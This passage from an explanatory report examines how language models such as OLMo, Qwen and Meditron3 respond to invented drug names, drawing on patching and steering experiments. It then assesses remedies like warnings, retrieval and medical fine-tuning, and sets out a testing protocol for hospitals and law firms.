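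In OLMo, patching had a strong effect at the last token of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and in later layers at the final token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Copying states from a name with a real stem and an invented affix had a much weaker effect. Mo and colleagues infer that the model first combines the affix information at the end of the name and later passes it to the final token.

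Qwen showed the same pattern, as did Meditron3 in the multiple-choice task. In Meditron3, patching the name's last token raised the probability by up to 0.18 (in layer 4), and patching the prompt's last token raised it by up to 0.27 (in layer 25). Patching the name's first token raised it by at most 0.004.

Part of the early effect is expected because most affixes come at the end of the name, so patching the last token in an early layer partly restores the real ending. If that explained the whole effect, it should be strongest at the very start of the network. It peaks a few layers later, which suggests that the last token's state has by then taken in information from the earlier tokens in the name.

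The researchers also compared patches from real drug names with patches from their invented counterparts. The two had nearly the same effect for affix-driven drugs, but the real name had a larger effect for holistic drugs. This result partly follows from how they defined the groups, since a drug counts as affix-driven when an invented name with the same ending gets a similar response. But the comparison also shows that the groups already differ in the early and middle layers, which does not follow from the definition.

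Patching is an intervention, so it provides causal evidence that a correlation can't. But the evidence applies to the prompts tested, which covered fewer than a tenth of the affixes, all chosen because the model responded to the real drug. A successful patch also shows only that a state is enough to change the answer. The model may also get from the name to the same answer in other ways.

### Assembling a name from its tokens

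A model has to combine the pieces of a name before it can treat them as a word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to study how this happens. They took English words that normally form a single token, split them in two, and checked whether the model's late internal state matched the one for the intact word. In Llama 2, the state for "po" and "or" matched the one for "poor" well, but the state for "err" and "or" matched the one for "error" badly.

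Copying parts of the successful runs into the failed ones showed that most of the processing took place in layer 1, the second layer when counting from zero. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, brought in a signal from the first piece. The feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, then combined that signal with the second piece. When the pairs of words differed only in their first piece, copying the attention output closed 53% of the gap between failed and successful runs. When they differed only in the second piece, copying the attention output closed just 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%.

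The same two steps appeared in twelve models, within the first 6% to 30% of their layers. In OLMo, which has 32 layers, that would be roughly the first two to ten, where Mo and colleagues also found the effect of the affix. Their patching therefore can't easily distinguish a state that assembles the name from one that links the name to a drug class.

The way a word is split can matter even when one piece is a familiar word. Llama 2 processed "ad" and "vanced" much like the intact word "advanced", predicting a continuation such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" or "iet", as though the "d" had started a new word. The same error could occur with a drug name if its last piece looked like the start of another word. But many drug names never form a single token, and Busigin and Pinter had to exclude such words because there is no intact version to compare them with.

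Yang and colleagues' study of word recovery also points to the early layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, these layers recovered only about a quarter of the original tokens, but accuracy depended far more on that quarter than on the many tokens recovered later. Being able to read a word from a model's internal state therefore doesn't show that the model's accuracy still depends on it.

### A single direction that changes the answer

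Mo and colleagues next looked for something that would control OLMo's answer but was simpler than a whole internal state. The state at one token is a long list of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that list, and each state has a position along it, just as each place on a map has an east-west position.

To find a useful direction, they paired invented names that had the same affix but got different answers. Suppose OLMo chooses the penicillin definition for dimicillin but "non-existent drug" for wugcillin. The training procedure searches for a direction u such that moving the first name to the second name's position along u, and changing nothing else, makes the model answer as it does for the second:

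new state = h₁ + [(h₂ − h₁) · u] u

Here h₁ and h₂ are the states at the last token of the two names, and u has length 1. The researchers ran a separate search in each layer.

The best results came from layers 7 to 10, where a single direction accounted for about 85% of the divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities and flipped the model's top answer in 45% of cases. The second figure can be lower because most of the divergence can disappear without changing the top answer. For example, suppose there are only two options, and the model gives the definition a probability of 0.80 for one name and 0.30 for the other. Lowering 0.80 to 0.51 removes about 82% of the divergence, but the definition is still the top answer.

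They then took invented names that had been kept out of the search and pushed the state along the direction without using a second name. A hard push in layer 8 switched OLMo's answer to "non-existent drug" for 84% of the names where it had strongly favored the definition. A push the other way switched its answer to the definition for 76% of the names where it had strongly favored "non-existent drug".

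A hard push might change the answer simply by disturbing the model, so the researchers ran several controls. Pushing along a random direction in layer 8, or along a direction found by the same search in layer 23, had almost no effect. Pushing along the average difference between the states of accepted and rejected names flipped only 30% of the rejected names. The result therefore depends on both the layer and the particular direction.

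The controls don't establish that the direction is about affixes, though. Both names in each training pair had the same affix, but OLMo accepted one and rejected the other, so the search may have found a general signal for whether a name belongs to something real. Mo and colleagues call it an axis of affix-reliance, but they found and tested it only on invented names with real affixes. If pushing dimiglimto along the same direction made OLMo accept the name without favouring any drug class, that would suggest the direction is about acceptance. The same test on fictitious towns or people would show whether it is specific to drugs.

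### What OLMo learned first

The checkpoints show when these responses developed. Mo and colleagues chose 50 affix-driven drugs and 50 holistic ones, based on the finished model's behaviour. At each checkpoint, they put each drug's name into five sentence patterns, such as one saying what type of thing the drug is, and compared the probability the model gave to the correct class definition with the probability it gave to one from an unrelated class.

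For the affix-driven drugs, the model began to favour the right class early in training for both the real names and their invented counterparts. For the holistic drugs, it did so later for the real names, and the invented ones stayed well behind. Names with no real parts scored low throughout, so the model wasn't just becoming more likely to accept any definition.

This order fits the theory that a rule shared by many drugs is easier to learn than facts about each one. It also resembles the results of Chan and colleagues, whose models used a simple cue before they learned the correct comparison. But Mo and colleagues observed training without changing the text, so they can't show what caused the order. They also compared two different sets of drugs. The affix-driven drugs may have more common or more consistent affixes, which would make their classes easier to learn.

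The measure is also limited to drug classes. In this test, a drug is holistic if the model recognises its class only from the full name. That doesn't show when, or whether, the model learned the drug's dose, side effects or interactions. A better test of whether the model learns the class first would be to follow a single drug through training, with questions about both its class and those details.

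### Models that outsiders can't open

Mo and colleagues patched only models with about 7 billion parameters, and they searched for a controlling direction only in OLMo. With enough computing power, the same methods would work on much larger models with public weights, but counting frequencies would also require the training text. Nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis of drug names in a large closed model.

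Gemini 3 Flash responded to real affixes in invented names, as OLMo did, but that doesn't show that the two models process the names the same way. Google could run these tests on its own model, but outside researchers can only make inferences from its answers.

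## Trials of remedies and how to test a system

Users of a closed model can change its instructions, give it reference text and check its answers, but they can't retrain it or alter its internal states. Developers can also change its training. Any of these remedies might make a model reject more invented names, but so would an instruction to reject every name. A fair trial therefore also has to measure how the model answers questions about real drugs and real cases, and few trials have done so.

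| Remedy | Tested on a medical task? | Effect on real drugs or true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for reasoning first | Yes, on drug names | Models rejected slightly more real drugs |
| One-line warning | Yes, on invented clinical terms | Unknown, because every query contained a fake detail |
| Retrieval | Yes, on ingredient lists | The model rejected no true lists |
| Further medical training | Yes, on drug names | The model accepted more real drugs, but many more fake ones |
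| Embeddings that carry spelling | No, only on spelling and general tests | Unknown |
| More varied sentence patterns | No, only proposed | Unknown |

### Asking for reasoning, or giving a warning

Mo and colleagues told models to think through the evidence and write a short rationale before they chose an answer. With this prompt, the models chose "non-existent drug" more often for invented names and were less likely to endorse an invented drug as a treatment. They also rejected real drugs slightly more often. The paper shows these results in bar charts without percentages, so the relative size of the two effects is unclear.

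That rate matters because a prompt that made a model reject more names, both real and invented, would produce both changes. Reasoning helps a model tell real drugs from invented ones only if it lowers acceptance of the invented ones much more. The word "slightly" suggests that it did, but a hospital would need the numbers.

According to HealthDay (2025), Omar and colleagues tested a one-line warning that told models to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. Averaged over six models, the share of answers that elaborated on an invented clinical term fell from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, it fell from 53% to 23%. The average reduction was a third, although one of the researchers described the warning as cutting errors nearly in half.

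Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, made no significant difference. This fits the theory that the false answer is often the most probable one, because always picking the most probable token would then produce the false answer more consistently.

All 300 queries contained a fabricated detail, so the trial can't show whether the warning also makes models dismiss real but unfamiliar tests and diseases. It is also unclear how well the warning works on newer models. Respan, a software vendor, describes a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5 elaborated on the fake detail 65% of the time without a warning, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. If that summary is accurate, newer models are not necessarily safer, but the summary includes no figure for GPT-5 with the warning.

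### What it costs to reject a real drug

Suppose a hospital's system receives 1,000 questions about medicines, and ten of them contain a fake name. A new setting catches eight fakes that the old one missed, but it also rejects 2% of the real drugs:

real drugs wrongly rejected = 0.02 × 990 ≈ 20

The system now rejects 28 more names than before, but only eight of those rejections are correct. The other rejections leave about 20 patients without an answer to a reasonable question about a real medicine.

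The balance depends heavily on how common fake names are. The table assumes the setting always catches an extra 80% of the fakes and rejects 2% of the real drugs.

| Fake names per 1,000 questions | Extra fakes caught | Real drugs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 20 |
| 10 | 8 | 20 |
| 100 | 80 | 18 |
| 500 | 400 | 10 |

The new setting looks excellent in the last row, which resembles a laboratory test with equal numbers of real and fake names. A hospital probably sees far fewer fake names, so it should use its own records to estimate how often they occur before it relies on a published score.

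With ten fakes per 1,000 questions, the setting does more good than harm only if accepting a fake is more than 2.5 times as harmful as rejecting a real drug (20 / 8 = 2.5). The harm of a rejection depends on its wording. "This drug does not exist" could persuade a patient to stop taking a real medicine, while "I can't find this name, so please check the spelling on the packet" delays her by a minute. A system that asks users to check unfamiliar names can therefore raise many more false alarms and still do more good than harm.

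The average of 2% may also hide differences between patients. If a model mainly rejects drug names that were rare in its training data, most of the wrongly rejected questions will come from patients who take rare drugs.

### Looking up the name

Retrieval gives a model facts that it may not have learned in training. Li and colleagues tested it on checking ingredient lists for traditional Chinese medicines. For each question, the system searched the official pharmacopoeia and put the ten most relevant entries into the prompt of a small general model, LLaMA3-Chinese-8B-Instruct.

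Without the entries, the model had answered "yes" to all 220 lists and scored 50%. With them, it scored 82.27%. It accepted all 110 true lists, and its precision of 73.82% reveals how many false ones it also accepted:

false lists accepted = 110 / 0.7382 − 110 ≈ 39

The model still approved more than a third of the 110 false lists, which is surprising because the researchers took the correct answers from the same pharmacopoeia the system searched. Either the search missed the right entry or the model failed to use it, and the scores don't show which.

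The new prompt also warned the model not to infer ingredients from the literal meaning of a name and to be careful with common herbs, so some of the improvement may come from the warning. A run with the warning but no pharmacopoeia entries would have shown how much the warning contributed.

Every medicine in the trial had an entry in the pharmacopoeia, so the trial didn't test invented drugs, which have none. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) uses the term "abstention failure" for cases where a system answers a question it should have declined. In its example, a user asks how much a company raised in December 2018. The search returns text about the company in 2018 that doesn't mention fundraising, and the model answers anyway.

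The same thing could happen with dimicillin. Many search programs rank passages by similarity and return the top few, even if none is a good match. A question about dimicillin and pneumonia might bring back genuine text about ampicillin, which would make a false answer look well supported.

A limit on spelling differences helps only partly. One can measure the difference between two names by counting the letters added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other. "Ampicilin" is one change from ampicillin, so a program that allows one change will correct the misspelling. Dimicillin, an invented drug, is three changes from ampicillin, so a program that allows three will treat it as a misspelling of that antibiotic. Three changes also separate some real drugs, such as antazoline and naphazoline, or hydralazine and hydroxyzine. If the database lacked one drug in such a pair, the same program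 could return the other.

Allowing only one change would avoid these mistakes, but it would also reject names with two typing errors. A safer design would look for an exact match in a drug database before the model writes anything. If it found none, it would show the user the closest names and ask which one she meant. The database would need brand names, regional names such as paracetamol and acetaminophen, and frequent updates, or the system would reject real drugs. Li and colleagues' trial doesn't test this design. A trial that did would need to include real, misspelled and invented names.

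Even when a model retrieves the right passage, its answer may be unsound because it can add claims that the passage doesn't contain. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that when GPT-4 answered medical questions with retrieval, 30% of its individual statements were unsupported. That result is old, but a test of retrieval should measure this failure separately.

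### Changing the training

Shaib and colleagues recommend training models on a wider variety of sentence patterns within each subject area. If geography questions came in many patterns and other subjects used the same ones, the pattern would no longer reveal the subject. They didn't test the recommendation by training a model this way.

Experiments on other cues suggest that this kind of change can help. Chan and colleagues made small models rely less on familiar country names by evening out how often the names appeared. Xue and colleagues reduced needless refusals by adding harmless requests that matched the harmful ones. Neither experiment shows whether training on several phrasings of the same patient's message would make medical advice more stable.

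Training on more varied sentences wouldn't remove the effect of drug-name endings, because the link between -cillin and penicillins is real. A model needs to keep that link and also learn to recognize unfamiliar names. Developers could try to teach this by adding invented names to the training examples, with answers such as "I don't know this drug, but its ending suggests a penicillin".

Some real drug names, like the invented name dimicillin, never appear in OLMo's training text. If the model were trained to answer "no such drug exists" whenever a name was new, it would wrongly deny that some real medicines exist. The answer "I don't know this drug" would be true whether the name was real or invented, and the system could then consult a database.

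Another proposal is to build spelling into the model. Rabe and colleagues averaged each token's usual embedding with a second one computed from the token's first 16 bytes, which in English are normally its first 16 letters. They trained models with and without this change on the same text in the same order, so differences between the models should come mainly from the embeddings.

The change raised the largest model's accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Both versions scored zero on 100 word-reversal tasks, typically writing the word forwards. On ordinary text, the model with the new embeddings reached the same test loss with about 8% less computation. However, the largest model had fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test it on drug names, doses or legal text.

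Making a model better at spelling might not make it more careful about unfamiliar drugs. The model could notice that "ampicilin" is one letter short, but it could also recognise -cillin more easily in dimicillin, which would strengthen the affix effect. A trial would have to measure both.

Developers might also control the affix effect by changing a model's internal state as it runs. Mo and colleagues did this with OLMo, but they didn't test whether the same change makes the model reject real drugs.

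### Why medical training can backfire

Extra medical training might seem the obvious way to reduce errors about drugs. Comparing Meditron3 with Qwen, the general model it came from, shows how it can fail. These figures combine Mo and colleagues' results for all 653 drugs and their invented counterparts:

| Model | Real drugs accepted | Fake drugs accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 74% | 36% | 38 points |
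| Meditron3 | 86% | 71% | 15 points |

Meditron3 accepted more of the real drugs, but its acceptance of fake drugs rose almost three times as much. A test without invented names would miss this and make the medical training look successful. When the models had to choose between "yes" and "no", Meditron3 favoured "yes" for 92% of the fake names, compared with 55% for Qwen.

One possible reason is that medical training material seldom mentions fake drugs, so a model trained on it becomes more likely to treat any name in a treatment question as a real drug.

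Alternatively, the extra training may weaken caution that the model learned earlier, when its developers turned it into a general assistant. If medical examples raised the prior for drugs, Meditron3 should accept more invented drugs than Qwen but about as many invented towns. If the training weakened caution in general, Meditron3 should accept more of both.

Developers could test a remedy by training two copies of a model on the same medical text and giving only one copy extra training questions about invented drugs. They would compare the copies on new invented names and on rare real drugs. The test needs the rare drugs because the extra questions might only teach the model to reject unfamiliar names.

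### A test for a hospital or law firm

A general benchmark won't show whether a particular system relies on a particular cue. A hospital or law firm can find out with a small test of its own:

1. Name the cue, such as the ending of a drug name or the format of a case citation.
2. Write matched items in which the cue is present, absent or misleading, as in the table below.
3. Accept "I can't find this" as a correct answer for invented items. Leave that option out of most of the questions, because it hints that the name may be fake and real users won't offer it.
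4. Write several variants of each item (Mo and colleagues used ten), and ask some questions twice in identical words as a control.
5. Have experts confirm that the reworded items keep their meaning, as physicians did for Gallifant and colleagues when they swapped brand and generic names. The experts shouldn't see the model's answers first.
6. Test the whole system that staff will use, including its instructions and search tools, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

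| Type of item | Hospital | Law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Ampicillin | A real decision with its citation |
| Reworded | Ampicillin under a brand name | The same decision in another citation style |
| Invented, with the cue | Dimicillin | A well-formed citation to a page where no decision begins |
| Invented, without the cue | Dimiglimto | An invented case name with no citation |
| Misleading cue | Stanozolol, a steroid whose name ends like a beta-blocker's | A genuine citation attached to the wrong case name |

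The report should give accuracy for each type of item, since a single average would hide the trade-off between accepting fakes and rejecting real names. It should also give the share of reworded items whose answers changed, the difference in acceptance rates between invented names with the cue and those without it, and the number of errors on the misleading items.

A small test can miss rare errors. If a system wrongly rejects 2% of real drugs, a test on 50 randomly chosen real drugs has a 36% chance of showing no errors (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). A hospital would need to test about 150 real drugs and find no wrong rejections to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. Ten variants of one question don't count as ten drugs, because the model may get all ten wrong for the same reason.

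When the suspected cue is a sentence pattern, the tester can reuse Shaib and colleagues' comparison of usual and unfamiliar patterns. If the model scores well in every version, it has probably memorised the fact. If it still gives the expected answer after the tester breaks the meaning, but only in the usual pattern, it is probably relying on the pattern.

A test needs to grade errors as well as count them, because some do far more damage than others. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontics questions that three outside specialists had validated. Forty-five of the questions named something that doesn't exist, so the researchers could count any substantive elaboration on it as unsupported. They then graded the errors by severity, since a clinician might act on a fabricated treatment protocol but not on a fabricated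 reference. A law firm could likewise grade a wrong page number as less severe than a nonexistent precedent.

The tester should make up new names instead of reusing published ones such as dimicillin, and should keep them private.

### What a user can do

The most useful precaution is to confirm that the drug or case exists before relying on what the answer says about it. Checking the details first can mislead, because an answer about an invented drug often contains true facts about a real one. A patient can check the drug's exact spelling against the packet or an official medicines database, or ask a pharmacist. A lawyer can open the decision and read the passage that supposedly supports the claim.

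HealthDay advises people to tell the chatbot to use only clinically validated information, an instruction similar to the warning that reduced errors in the trial. It also advises them to avoid made-up terms, but that won't help someone who copied a term from a website without knowing it was fake.

Asking the same question in different words, each time in a new conversation, can reveal an unstable answer. Agreement between the answers is weaker evidence that they are correct, since a model that relies on the ending -cillin in a drug's name may give the same wrong answer every time.

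Asking a model why it gave an answer is of limited use, because it can generate a plausible explanation that doesn't describe what influenced the answer. In Mo and colleagues' tests, Meditron3's explanations hardly ever mentioned the name's ending, even when the name was invented and the ending was the only clue.

Changing the question gives better evidence. Someone with an answer about antazoline could start a new conversation and ask the same question about "wugazoline". If the two answers are nearly the same, the ending and the rest of the question were enough to produce the first one, whatever reason the model gave. If the model rejects "wugazoline", it doesn't accept every name with that ending, but the user still has to check its answer about antazoline.
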